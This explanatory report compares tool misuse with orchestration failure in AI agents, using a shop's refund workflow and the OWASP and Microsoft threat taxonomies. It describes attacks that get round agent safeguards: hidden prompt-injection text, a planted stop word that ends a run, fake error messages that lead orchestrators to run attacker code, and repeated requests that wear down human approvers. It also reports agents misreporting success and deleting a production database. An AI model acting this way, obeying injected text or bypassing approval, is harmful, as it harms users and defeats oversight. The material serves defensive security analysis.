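# Tool Misuse and Orchestration Failure in AI Agents: Telling Them Apart and Choosing Controls

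## How agents call tools and how workflows order the calls

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works on a task by using other software, for example to query a database, send an email or move money. In tool misuse, a single bad request can do harm, such as a payment of the wrong amount. In orchestration failure, the harm can come from requests that would each look fine alone, because they run in the wrong order, or because one runs twice or never runs. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a fix. A limit on the size of each payment stops an overpayment, but not a correct payment that goes out twice.

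For example, a customer asks a shop to refund an $80 order. The shop's agent has five steps to complete: look up the order, check that it is eligible, approve the refund, pay the customer, and notify her. The agent's credential, a key that the payment service accepts as proof of identity, allows refunds of up to $10,000.

### From the model's output to the payment

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* divides an agent into three parts: a model that reasons and decides, tools, which are the outside functions through which the agent acts, and instructions that set out how it should behave. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes a tool for refunding lost orders among its examples. The developer describes each tool to the model with a name, a few words on when to use it, and a schema, which formally lists the tool's arguments and their types. A payment tool might take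 an order number and an amount.

A tool call is one request to run such a function, with its arguments and under a given identity. The model itself runs nothing. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it emits a structured request, and ordinary program code carries the request out. For the refund, one call goes like this:

1. The application sends the model the customer's message, the instructions and the list of tools.
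2. The model returns a block of structured text with the name of the payment tool, the order number and the amount, 80.
3. The application's code reads the block and sends a request to the payment service, with the shop's credential attached.
4. The payment service checks the credential, finds the amount under the $10,000 limit and moves the money.
5. The application sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far. The model then emits another call or writes its final reply.

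The call is only text until step 3, so the shop's own code can still block it between steps 2 and 3. This isn't always possible, because Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives those calls only after they have run.

The routine checks along this path don't establish whether a refund is correct. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments match the schema, but 8,000 passes as easily as 80 because the schema doesn't include the price of the order. The payment service checks the credential and the ceiling but has no access to the conversation. A refund the customer deserves arrives with the same key as one the model got wrong. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, adds that agents often act under machine accounts and service keys, which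 may lack the session-by-session oversight that human users get.

A single response can also contain several calls. By default, according to OpenAI, the model determines when to use tools and how many to use, but a developer can force a particular call, restrict the model to a subset of the tools, or turn off parallel calls. If the model requests the approval and the payment in the same response, it has requested the payment before it could see the result of the approval, so the order can be wrong even if each request is correct.

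### Who decides the next step

The orchestrator is the program code or model that decides which step runs next. The control flow is the order it produces, including branches, repeats and stops. The trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls in one run. For example, a proper refund leaves a trace of five calls: look up, check, approve, pay and notify.

OWASP describes a range of orchestration styles, from hardcoded steps, to designs constrained by program code or a finite-state machine, to fully conversational systems that depend entirely on the model's reasoning. *Multi-Agent Architecture*, a page in the manual for the open-source workflow engine Conductor, distinguishes designs by whether decisions come from the model, the graph of steps, or the developer.

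At the hardcoded end, a program calls the five refund steps in turn and uses the model only inside them, perhaps to read the customer's complaint and judge whether it meets the refund policy. A workflow engine is an orchestrator of this sort, with its steps and transitions fixed in code. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "workflow" for systems that follow predefined code paths, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Most people use "agent" for both, and a shop could build its refund agent either way. Anthropic describes a simple workflow called prompt chaining, in which each model call works on the output of the previous one and the developer can add a programmed check, called a gate, between calls. With a gate after the approval step, the model's output cannot trigger the payment early, because the program has not yet reached the code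 that pays. The program can still have faults. Engines such as Conductor also retry failed steps automatically, which is useful for other steps but could pay the customer twice if the retried step is a payment.

A finite-state machine allows more movement. It consists of named states, one of them active at a time, and rules for moving between them. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. Its design has a set of states *S*, a starting state, some final states, and a transition function δ: *S* × Γ\* → *S*, which determines the next state from the current state and the history of messages so far, Γ\*. On entering a state, the system runs that state's actions, which may be a model call, a tool call or a fixed prompt. A counter caps the number of transitions so that the run cannot loop forever. For database questions, the states were initialise, observe,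 solve, verify, error and end. Some transitions depend on simple text matching. For example, an error message from the database sends the run to the error state. For other transitions, the system asks a model, for instance, whether the problem is solved.

The developer fixes which transitions exist, though a model may still choose among them. In a state machine for refunds, the only transition into the pay state would come from the approve state. This enforces the order only if the payment tool is unavailable in every other state. If every state offers every tool, the model can pay from the look-up state without changing state.

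Wu and colleagues compared their state machine with ReAct, a method that gives the model a single prompt and has it alternate between reasoning and acting. On 1,034 database tasks with GPT-4-Turbo, the state machine solved 69% and ReAct solved 60%, and the state machine cost about a quarter as much. They also rewrote the ReAct prompt to describe the better order of steps. This raised GPT-3.5 from 51% to 58%, but it reached 64% with the state machine. GPT-4-Turbo did slightly worse with the new prompt. At least for those models, building the order into the program worked better than describing it in the prompt. The models date from 2023, and the tasks measured success at database queries, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would skip an approval.

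*MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, still uses this design. The model reasons and calls tools freely within a state, but a plan passes to the next phase only after a human engineer approves it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) criticises earlier state-machine agents because developers fix the states before the run begins, and nothing the agent learns during the run can change them. The workflow may therefore lack a step that an unusual case needs, such as a customer who paid half by card and half by gift voucher.

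Further along the range, a model assigns the work. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two arrangements. In a handoff, control moves to a specialist, as when a triage agent reads a message and passes the conversation to a refund agent. In the other arrangement, a manager agent keeps control and calls specialists as tools. Microsoft's Agent Framework offers a similar choice, from a sequential pattern, in which agents run in a defined order, to Magentic, in which a manager agent coordinates specialists as the work proceeds. Delegation makes the trace harder to read. A single call in the manager's record, such as "process this refund", may contain a whole run of calls, including the payment, and a reviewer who looks only at the top level will not see their order.

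Delegation may also be a poor fit for a refund. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the previous one or when the developer needs a fixed graph of steps, and both are true of a refund.

At the far end, one model picks every next step. The program around it is a simple loop that runs the tools the model requests, returns the results and repeats until the model requests no more. The five-step order is then written only in the model's instructions, if anywhere. Anthropic recommends this design for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted, and warns of higher costs and compounding errors. It also says developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations, which limits how long the agent runs but doesn't enforce the order of its steps.

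In this last design, the model is the orchestrator. Each tool call it makes is both an action and a decision about what comes next, which is much of the reason tool misuse is hard to distinguish from orchestration failure.

### The terms

Tool misuse is a permitted call whose choice of tool or arguments is wrong for the task, judged without considering the other calls in the trace. The judgment still requires the facts of the task, since nobody can tell that $8,000 is wrong without knowing that the order cost $80. OWASP's "Tool Misuse" category is broader than this definition and includes harmful chains of calls.

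Orchestration failure is harm caused by which steps ran, in what order, or how often, even though each call may be acceptable by itself. Neither orchestration failure nor tool misuse requires an attacker.

Defences divide the same way. A call-level control allows or refuses a single call based on the call itself. A workflow-level control constrains which steps occur, how many there are, or their order.

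Prompt injection can cause either tool misuse or orchestration failure. It happens when a model follows text in the material an agent reads as if it were an instruction. The text can be in an email, a web page or a customer's complaint, and it need not be visible to people, according to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant has no direct access to the system. A language model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far, and it has no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV. For this reason, David C doubts that anyone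 will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider. He argues that once the model can call tools, developers should assume that an attacker could do as much harm through it as with direct access to those tools.

That is the argument for least privilege. *Least privilege*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the principle as restricting the access of users, or of processes acting for them, to the minimum necessary for their assigned tasks. The shop's refund credential far exceeds that minimum, because it gives the agent authority over $10,000 when this order requires only $80.

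### Four refunds that go wrong

In case A, the five steps run in the right order, once each, but the agent pays $8,000. This is tool misuse because the payment is wrong regardless of what came before or after it. A trace that recorded only tool names would look the same as the trace of a correct refund, and the credential also permits the payment. OWASP describes a similar case in which an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. In case A, a misplaced decimal point could cause the error without an attacker.

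In case B, the agent pays $80 before approval. The tool, customer and amount are all correct, and the same call would have been routine after approval. This is an orchestration failure even if approval comes later, because the approval step could no longer stop the payment.

In Case C, the workflow engine sends the approved $80 payment, gets no answer within its time limit and runs the step again, so the customer receives $160. A timeout does not prove that the payment failed, because the money may have gone through and only the reply been lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, opens its reliability rules with this warning. Never retrying is also unsafe, because some customers would then get no refund. A common safeguard is an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the payment service recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice. It works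 only if the service supports the key and the caller sends the same one when it retries.

In case C, the engine repeats the $80 payment and the model makes no mistake. Either payment would have been right on its own, so this is an orchestration failure. When a model handles the retry, it can also get it wrong. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this on four synthetic software-engineering tasks in which a valid key was available. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when an extra key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time.

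In Case D, a customer's message contains hidden instructions. The model follows them, reads other customers' records and emails those records to an outside address. The agent has permission to make all of these calls, since a support agent has ordinary reasons to read customer records and send email.

Whether case D is tool misuse or orchestration failure is disputed. OWASP lists an almost identical attack on a customer service agent under Tool Misuse. The email could be considered a bad call, since its contents and recipient have no place in a refund. The sequence could also be considered the failure, since no refund requires a bulk read of records followed by a message to an outsider. If the shop had a workflow engine, there would at least be a written order of steps to compare the run with. When the model picks each step as it goes, there is no such order, so it is less clear what the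 run departed from.

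## The case for counting harmful chains of calls as tool misuse

An attack like case D is Tool Misuse in OWASP's scheme, the second (T2) of the 17 threats in its threat guide. OWASP defines Tool Misuse as an attacker using deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools within the permissions it already has. In its fuller description, OWASP adds that the attack exploits the agent's ability to chain tools into sequences of apparently legitimate actions, which makes it hard to detect. The category therefore already includes harmful chains of calls.

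Tool Misuse (T2) is limited to what an agent already has permission to do, however many calls it makes. If an attacker gets an expenses agent to switch from a restricted role to an administrator's, OWASP calls that Privilege Compromise (T3). If the agent exports customer records and emails them out using access it already had, that is Tool Misuse. Because the agent in a T2 attack already has every permission it uses, better authentication would not help, but narrower permissions might, whether the attack takes one call or a chain.

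The line is somewhat blurry. In its discussion of privilege, OWASP also describes an agent that retrieves sensitive data through an outside service and puts it in a reply the user can see. This sounds a lot like T2, because each tool's own restrictions hold but the combination gets around them.

### One wrong argument, one harmful chain

Two scenarios under T2 show how wide the category is. "Parameter Pollution Exploitation" is the case in which the agent booked 500 seats instead of one. Anyone who compares the booking call with the customer's request can see the error, as with the refund in case A. In "Tool Chain Manipulation", the attacker gets a customer service agent to extract records of high-value customers and then send them out through an automated email system. Both steps are routine, as in case D, but the damage depends on their order, because an email sent before the records were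 extracted could not contain them.

Under the definitions used here, the booking is tool misuse, and the chain is arguably an orchestration failure. OWASP lists them next to each other without comment. Three of the other four T2 scenarios differ mainly in how the attacker gets in: false entries in the agent's memory, poisoned content in a database it searches, or a prompt injection that ends in a malicious shell command. In the remaining one, a document system mass-produces and distributes phishing material.

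The worked examples later in the guide also include both single calls and chains. A smart-home agent clears the intrusion logs with a single call. An expenses agent reads a malformed invoice, exports customer records and emails them to the attacker's domain. According to OWASP, it makes no further check because the email tool is a trusted function. An office assistant searches a user's private data and leaks it by sending the attacker a calendar invitation. These are illustrations without incident counts, so they can't show whether single calls or chains do more harm in practice.

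### Where the workflow failures are

None of the guide's 17 threats is orchestration failure as such. Failures in the order, number or presence of steps appear throughout the guide, usually classified by how the attacker gets in or which part of the system the attacker controls.

| Scenario in OWASP's guide | OWASP's category | What goes wrong with the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Chain Manipulation | Tool Misuse (T2) | Reading records leads to an email to an outsider |
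| API Quota Depletion | Resource Overload (T4) | The agent calls outside services far too often |
| Direct Plan Injection | Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation (T6) | The attacker's chain of calls replaces the agent's plan |
| Reflection Loop Trap | Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation (T6) | The agent's self-analysis goes on without end |
| Workflow Engine Exploitation | Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks (T11) | Nothing; the harm is in the code that runs |
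| Orchestration Hijacking | Rogue Agents (T13) | Partial approvals take the place of a manual check |
| Agent Delegation Loop | Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems (T14) | Agents pass a request around until it seems already validated |
| Consent Flow Manipulation | Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse (T16) | A deletion goes ahead without the user's consent |

In "Workflow Engine Exploitation", an automation system runs model-written scripts that contain backdoors. The result would be just as bad if every step ran in the right order, so the scenario belongs under code execution (the "RCE" in the category's name stands for remote code execution), although its own name misleadingly suggests an orchestration failure.

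OWASP's "Orchestration Hijacking" scenario is a genuine example of a harmful chain of calls. A rogue agent, meaning a malicious or compromised one, routes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with low privileges. Each gives part of the approval, and the transaction never reaches the person who should have checked it. The harm comes from the route, since each partial approval might be acceptable alone. OWASP still classifies the scenario as a rogue agent problem. That category would no longer fit if an orchestrator that was badly designed but not rogue sent a transaction down the same route, even though the approval process would have the same gap.

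Plan injection overlaps almost completely with Tool Misuse. In the direct version, an attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and chain its tools to leak data or send unauthorised emails. This attack could leave the same trace as "Tool Chain Manipulation". OWASP acknowledges the overlap and lists agent hijacking, in which an agent takes in manipulated data and acts on it, under both T2 and T6.

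This makes some sense because the guide is a checklist for reviewing a system before anything has gone wrong. It has six questions, and each "yes" adds a group of threats to consider. A "yes" to whether the agent determines its own steps adds goal manipulation, and a "yes" to whether it acts through tools adds Tool Misuse. Both apply to a refund agent that plans for itself. If the shop moves the five steps into a workflow engine, the agent no longer plans, so plan injection drops off the list, but Tool Misuse stays because the engine still calls the payment service. A team that may change its orchestrator next year may prefer a category that still applies after the change.

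### ASI02 and ASI08

In December, with the help of more than 100 experts, OWASP (2025) published the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a shorter list of the most critical risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, together with version 1.1 of the threat guide, which they describe as synchronised with the new list. The entries that matter here are ASI02 (Tool Misuse and Exploitation) and ASI08 (Cascading Failures).

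John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work, explicitly includes sequences in ASI02. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes legitimate tools used in harmful sequences that remain "in policy" and within the right permissions. In his example, a tool accepts commands in ordinary language, such as a request to clean out old items and summarise the result. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then uses its permitted email or web tools to send the summary and the affected data to an outside address. The deletion is wrong by itself because those records weren't old, and sending the data out adds a harmful chain. A taxonomy with separate entries for bad calls and bad sequences would need both for this one incident.

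ASI02 also seems to be wider than T2. The threat guide's definition of T2 requires an attacker. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a vendor's guide to the entry, lists misalignment, unsafe delegation and ambiguous instructions as causes, along with prompt injection. It also attributes to OWASP the term "loop amplification", in which an agent repeats tool calls without limit, and illustrates it with an accident in a company's AI ordering system. So ASI02 covers wrong arguments, wrong sequences and at least some wrong counts, with or without an attacker.

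Under ASI08, Sotiropoulos describes a fault that spreads. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept the alert as authoritative and escalate it through their automated playbooks, until the organisation has shut down its own network. Adversa AI, a security vendor, calls propagation the defining characteristic of a cascading failure. The trade publication SC Media similarly reports that OWASP describes an initial defect that grows to affect the whole system, with symptoms including feedback loops and spread from one customer's system to another's.

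ASI02 therefore covers what an agent did with its tools, while ASI08 covers how far a fault spread afterwards. If the shop pays the $80 refund twice, as in case C, the duplicate payment is not itself a cascade. If a fraud-detection agent then reads the second payment as abuse by the customer, and an accounts agent freezes her account as a result, the shop has a cascade, but ASI08 still doesn't explain why the payment ran twice. In case B, the agent pays before approval, so the calls run in the wrong order but no fault spreads.

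"Cascading Failures" is mostly not the right category for workflow failures, despite its name. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, another vendor's summary, includes a pattern in which an orchestrator pushes a tainted software release to every connected agent. The fault in that example is in the release, and the orchestrator may be working perfectly.

On a Top 10 overview slide marked "Release Candidate", Sotiropoulos lists workflow hijacking among the results of Tool Misuse and also mentions it under Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and Rogue Agents (ASI10).

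### Why put everything at the tools

The best argument for OWASP's position is that the attacker uses the tools to do the damage. A hidden instruction in a customer's message gains the attacker nothing until the application's code runs a call. The theft of the records shows up in the log of tool calls even if the attacker began by poisoning a memory or impersonating another agent. A defender who puts all harmful tool calls in one category knows to check that log without first working out how the attacker got in.

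That can be hard to settle, and OWASP's own documents classify the same incidents differently. In one incident, an attacker planted a prompt in the code repository of Amazon Q, a coding agent, telling it to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published the update containing the prompt, though the prompt failed to run as intended. The threat guide lists this incident under Supply Chain Compromise, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues, writing at the same time, give it as their example of Tool Misuse. The coding agent at Replit that deleted a production database is a supply-chain case in the guide and a rogue agent in the announcement. Both readings of the Amazon Q case are reasonable, since the attacker came in through the supply chain and would have done the damage through the agent's tools.

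Another advantage of OWASP's category is that it doesn't depend on how developers divide functions among tools. Suppose the shop gives its agent one tool that reads customer records and another that sends email. The theft in case D is then a chain of calls. If a developer later combines the two into a single "export customer data" tool, the same attacker can steal the same records with one call. A taxonomy that separates bad calls from bad sequences would reclassify the attack, even though the code change made no difference to the customers, while OWASP's would keep it in the same category. The change does matter for choosing a fix, because the shop could remove or restrict the export tool, but it needs both of the separate tools for ordinary work.

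How this fits with older security catalogues is less certain. For general threats, OWASP refers readers to several sources, including MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. *Living off the agent*, from the security vendor Aviatrix, maps ASI02 to ATLAS and argues that an agent's tools deserve the same scrutiny as a privileged user account. The comparison works well for attacks that stay within granted permissions. But because the mapping starts from a tool category, it doesn't show whether ATLAS has a technique for disrupting the order of steps.

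Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer academic support in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of research on agent safety. They define isolation as keeping user input, tool access, execution, messages between agents and outside content separate, so that none of them takes control it shouldn't have. They divide an agent system at five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and the whole system and its environment. Since many attacks cross several boundaries, they classify each paper by the one where isolation first breaks.

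They place unsafe combinations of calls at the boundary between agent and tool. They say an agent can fail there by picking the wrong tool, giving a tool dangerous arguments, believing what a malicious tool returns, or combining calls that look reasonable into a harmful sequence. This account is close to OWASP's T2. Because a single call may look harmless while the whole run is unsafe, they want defenders to examine the full trace, including arguments, results and intermediate state. Even for coding agents, whose calls can do damage directly, they think the first failure often occurs when the agent selects, configures or trusts a tool too early.

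Jing and colleagues' rule supports OWASP less firmly when applied to case D, where the hidden instructions arrive in a customer's message. Isolation first breaks when the model treats that message as a command, which they would place at the boundary between user and agent. If the same text were in the order notes instead, the agent would read it in the result of its look-up call and the case would belong at the tool boundary, even though the calls that followed could be identical. The survey classifies cases by where the trouble starts, while the argument from means and damage is about where it ends up, and the two agree only some of the time.

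### One label, two repairs

The obvious objection is that a single label covers failures with different fixes. On the widest reading of ASI02, cases A, B and C are all Tool Misuse. In case A, the shop can block the $8,000 refund by comparing each payment with the price of the order. The same check passes the payment in case B, because $80 is the right amount and only the approval is missing, and it passes both payments in case C. If a team sees "Tool Misuse" on all three incident reports, adds the amount check and closes them, the shop will still pay some customers early and others twice.

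Even readers who accept the broad category seem to need to subdivide it. Adversa AI's guide to ASI02 lists wrong parameters, wrong context and wrong sequence together as the causes of misuse. It then divides misuse by intent, assigning guardrails and validation to accidents, and supply-chain security and verification to deliberate exploitation. A wrong amount and a wrong sequence therefore stay together whenever both are accidents. This division is less helpful for the refund agent, because the missing approval in case B needs the same fix whether an attacker caused it or the model acted too soon. By contrast, Microsoft and AIVSS, a project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, give attacks on the workflow their own entries.

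OWASP's defenders can reply that a taxonomy names threats and doesn't have to prescribe fixes. The threat guide mostly works this way. It gives a few lines of advice beside each threat but puts the detailed steps in six separate playbooks. The playbook for Tool Misuse also covers five other threats, and Privilege Compromise appears in two playbooks. The advice for Tool Misuse includes both limits on individual tools and monitoring for suspicious chains of commands, so readers are unlikely to conclude that every Tool Misuse attack needs the same fix.

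I think the reply justifies the label within the guide, but works less well when the label is used elsewhere. People put category names on incident tickets and count them at the end of the quarter, and a manager who sees three "Tool Misuse" incidents can't tell whether to pay for better argument checks or a workflow engine. An organization could keep OWASP's category and record separately whether the fault was in one call or in the sequence.

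The reply also works only if there is a threat to name. In case C nobody attacks the shop, so T2 doesn't apply. ASI02 allows for accidents, but loop amplification means an agent repeating calls without limit, and here a workflow engine repeats one payment once, after a timeout. Calling that Tool Misuse would mean blaming the payment tool or the agent for a retry that neither of them initiated.

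## The case for treating a subverted workflow as a separate threat

Microsoft gives attacks on the workflow their own category. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents in April 2025. Microsoft says the team drew on its own tests, other groups in the company and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, which cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It labels either kind "novel" if it is unique to agents and "existing" if other AI systems already had it.

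*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, classes "agent flow manipulation" as a novel security failure. An attacker compromises part of an agent system to end or change its workflow, so the system skips actions, adds them or runs them in a different order. The attacker might get in through a prompt, the software framework that runs the agents, or the network.

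In their example, a crafted prompt leads one agent to end its output with the word STOP. The framework treats that word as a command to finish, so the run ends early. Suppose the refund shop is a marketplace, and a seller who doesn't want to lose an $80 sale hides a line in the order notes. The model reads the notes during the look-up and ends its summary with the stop word, so the run ends and the customer never gets her money. The trace contains only the look-up call, and inspecting it will reveal nothing wrong because the look-up was correct.

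Faults in tools have separate entries. In "tool compromise", the attacker alters the tool itself, for example by changing a plugin's address so that it sends documents to the attacker. The agent still makes the right tool call at the right point. In "incorrect permissions", the agent has access that its users lack. For example, an HR agent that should give users only a list of action items also returns the raw personnel data behind it. For the refund agent, the equivalents would be a payment tool redirected to another bank account and the $10,000 credential. The shop could restore the tool and lower the credential's limit, but neither repair would stop the seller's trick with the order notes.

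The taxonomy has no single entry for tool misuse as this report defines it. An accidental $8,000 refund might count as a hallucination or a misinterpretation of instructions, both of which the taxonomy lists under safety.

The entry for flow manipulation also overlaps with other entries. Bryan and colleagues' example of indirect prompt injection is a planted document that adds a workflow step to send documents to the attacker. Adding an action is flow manipulation by their definition, so case D would fit both entries. The stop-word attack is a clearer example of a separate threat, because the attacker's text takes effect through a rule in the framework and needs no extra call.

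Version 2.0 followed in June 2026, after a year of tests on deployed systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announces seven more categories and lists flow manipulation among the original ones. It mentions no deletions, so flow manipulation probably remains in the taxonomy. The tests showed that some of the first version's predictions were wrong, but the announcement doesn't identify them or include flow manipulation among the findings it highlights.

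The closest finding is that testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other weakness. They wore reviewers down with repeated requests and manipulated systems that ask for approval only some of the time. A refund agent manipulated into skipping approval is an example of case B caused by an attacker. Microsoft classifies this as "human-in-the-loop bypass", so some of its best evidence for attacks on the order of steps appears under a different name.

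### A second OWASP list

OWASP's threat guide and its Top 10 have no separate entry for a subverted workflow, but OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) does. AIVSS, now at version 0.8, ranks ten core risks by how severe experts judged them to be, and three of them are relevant here.

| Risk and rank | What it covers | A workflow failure listed under it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Tool Misuse (1) | An agent's use of tools has harmful results | Endless calls to a costly tool |
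| Agent Cascading Failures (3) | A compromise in one agent spreads to other systems | Agents retry until they overwhelm core systems |
| Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation (4) | Attackers exploit how agents coordinate and communicate | Subverted orchestration logic re-routes a workflow |

OWASP separates orchestration exploitation from cascading failures by whether the agents behave as intended or make errors. In one of its orchestration scenarios, a compromised customer service agent sends fraudulent requests to financial agents, which carry them out because they trust the sender. The financial agents are doing what their developers built them to do, whereas the downstream agents in a cascade are making mistakes.

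OWASP acknowledges that its categories overlap. In one Tool Misuse scenario, an attacker hijacks an agent's control flow so that it sends spam through a legitimate email tool. Cascading Failures includes "harmful collaboration", in which agents each follow safe and valid instructions but together do damage. This needs no attacker and is very close to orchestration failure as defined here, although the description of Cascading Failures starts from a security compromise.

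The scores don't settle which risk is worse. AIVSS starts with a base score from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. It then adds a share of the distance to 10, depending on how far features of the agent amplify the problem:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*B* is the base score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, memory and access to tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* reflects whether attackers already exploit the weakness, and *M* reflects the defences in place. The worked examples set *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1, the value for weak or no defences.

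Orchestration exploitation has a base score *B* of 9.4 and an *F* of 9.5, which gives 9.95 and rounds to 10.0. Tool Misuse has the same *B* but an *F* of 9.0, which gives 9.92 and rounds to 9.9. The two examples differ on only one of the ten factors, persistence, because the orchestrator keeps its state across sessions and the other agent does not. The cascade example scores 9.4. Its base score is only 7.1, partly because the attacker must know enough about the system's internal logic to write a message that passes through one agent and disrupts the next.

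All three examples score in the Critical band (9.0 and above), and OWASP warns against ranking scores within a band. Each score is also for a single invented scenario, and a milder tool misuse scenario would score lower. Defences make a much larger difference. OWASP provisionally sets *M* at 0.67 for strong, validated defences, which would lower both the tool example and the orchestration example to Medium. By this measure, whether a shop's controls work against an attack matters more than the attack's label.

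So one OWASP project counts a harmful chain of calls as tool misuse, while another gives attacks on coordination their own entry. Microsoft's and OWASP's lists also share contributors. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, writes in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* that his team helped to shape OWASP's Top 10. The team that named flow manipulation also contributed to a list that has no entry for it.

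### When the agents refuse and the system complies

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) offers experimental evidence for a separate category. It tests three open-source multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models.

In a typical run, a user asks for the contents of a web page or a file. An orchestrator model assigns the reading to one agent, and another agent can run code. The attacker controls only the page or file, whose text imitates an error message. The reading agent passes the message on as if it were a report on its own task. The orchestrator then tries to work around the supposed error and sends the attacker's code to the agent that can run it.

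Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, such as status reports and error messages. The orchestrator uses metadata to choose the next step. In these systems, it could not reliably tell a real error from text an outsider had written to look like one. This is the confused deputy problem again. The deputy is the agent that reads the attacker's text, so the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a report from a trusted agent.

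In the main test, the attack came from a web page. Each pairing of a model with one of five set-ups had 60 trials, and an attack succeeded if the system would have run the attacker's code. By the paper's averages, attacks succeeded between 45% and 64% of the time, depending on the set-up. Three older prompt injection templates almost never worked. When the user openly asked for the same harmful action, GPT-4o complied in 0% of trials, but the malicious web page succeeded against it in between 58% and 90%.

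Two other results suggest that the orchestrator was at fault. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but still reported success, and the orchestrator then told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused, so another agent wrote its own harmful script and a third ran it.

The Crew AI tests also varied the orchestrator's model while the other agents kept theirs. Attacks succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o-mini in seven of eight comparisons. For the attacks that stole data, Triedman and colleagues suggest that a more capable orchestrator completes multi-step plans more reliably, including an attacker's.

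The attack also worked in an AutoGen set-up where no orchestrator chose the next agent, so the orchestrator's choices can't explain all of these failures. The agents ran in the order the developer had set, and the attack still succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. (The paper gives the average for this set-up as 58%, which is below all four of the results it should summarise, so its averages are only a rough guide.) The agents probably failed because each could see part of what the others had done, and so could act on the false report when its turn came. A refund engine with five fixed steps would have the same weakness if its payment step followed any instructions in the text passed along by earlier steps.

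The attack that Triedman and colleagues describe is prompt injection on the definition used here, because the model follows text in material that an agent reads, although they present it as distinct. Their comparison with older templates does show that wording aimed at the coordination between agents can succeed where other wording fails, a narrower but still useful claim. The success rates are dated, because newer models have replaced all four models tested. They also varied widely between frameworks. A malicious local file worked in 3% of MetaGPT trials, but in 58% to 77% with the other set-ups.

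### Three ways for an engine to fail

Microsoft's entry covers both a compromised framework and a crafted prompt, which need very different repairs. A workflow engine can also do harm when nobody has tampered with it and all its information is true. An investigator must therefore distinguish three possibilities.

The attacker may have compromised the engine's code. Bryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who gains access to the code that defines an agent system and adds a new agent, which hands over restricted data to anyone who asks a certain question. Vulnerabilities in real frameworks make such access plausible. Microsoft cites an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. One of them, CVE-2026-25253, allowed an attacker to run code remotely after a single click. An attacker with that much control over the refund engine could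 delete the approval step. The shop could no longer rely on the engine's checks or logs, since the attacker could change those too, but the payment service's own limit would still apply. The shop would have to patch the engine, restore the workflow and replace every credential the engine held.

With false signals, the engine's code is intact and follows its rules, but it acts on wrong information. The stop word and the fake error messages both work this way. Version 2.0 of Microsoft's taxonomy adds a related case, "inter-agent trust escalation", in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions and the orchestrator doesn't check. In the refund workflow, hidden text in a complaint might lead the model to write "approved" in the field the engine reads as the decision. The engine would then pay the refund in the correct order, because the approval step appears complete.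 Patching the engine would not help, so the shop needs to decide which signals the engine may accept, for instance by taking the approval from the approver's own system instead of from text the model wrote.

The last possibility is a faulty design. In case C, the timeout was real and the engine ran as programmed, but the retry rule was unsafe for payments. Attackers can exploit such faults without breaking into anything. OWASP describes criminals who send an online shop many purchase requests at once, so that its pricing agents miscalculate discounts and its inventory agents fail to reduce the stock. In an example from Bryan and colleagues, a crafted prompt makes a system call its reviewing agent 100,000 times because the developer set no limit. Fixing such a fault means changing the workflow itself, perhaps by adding a cap on repeats or an idempotency key.

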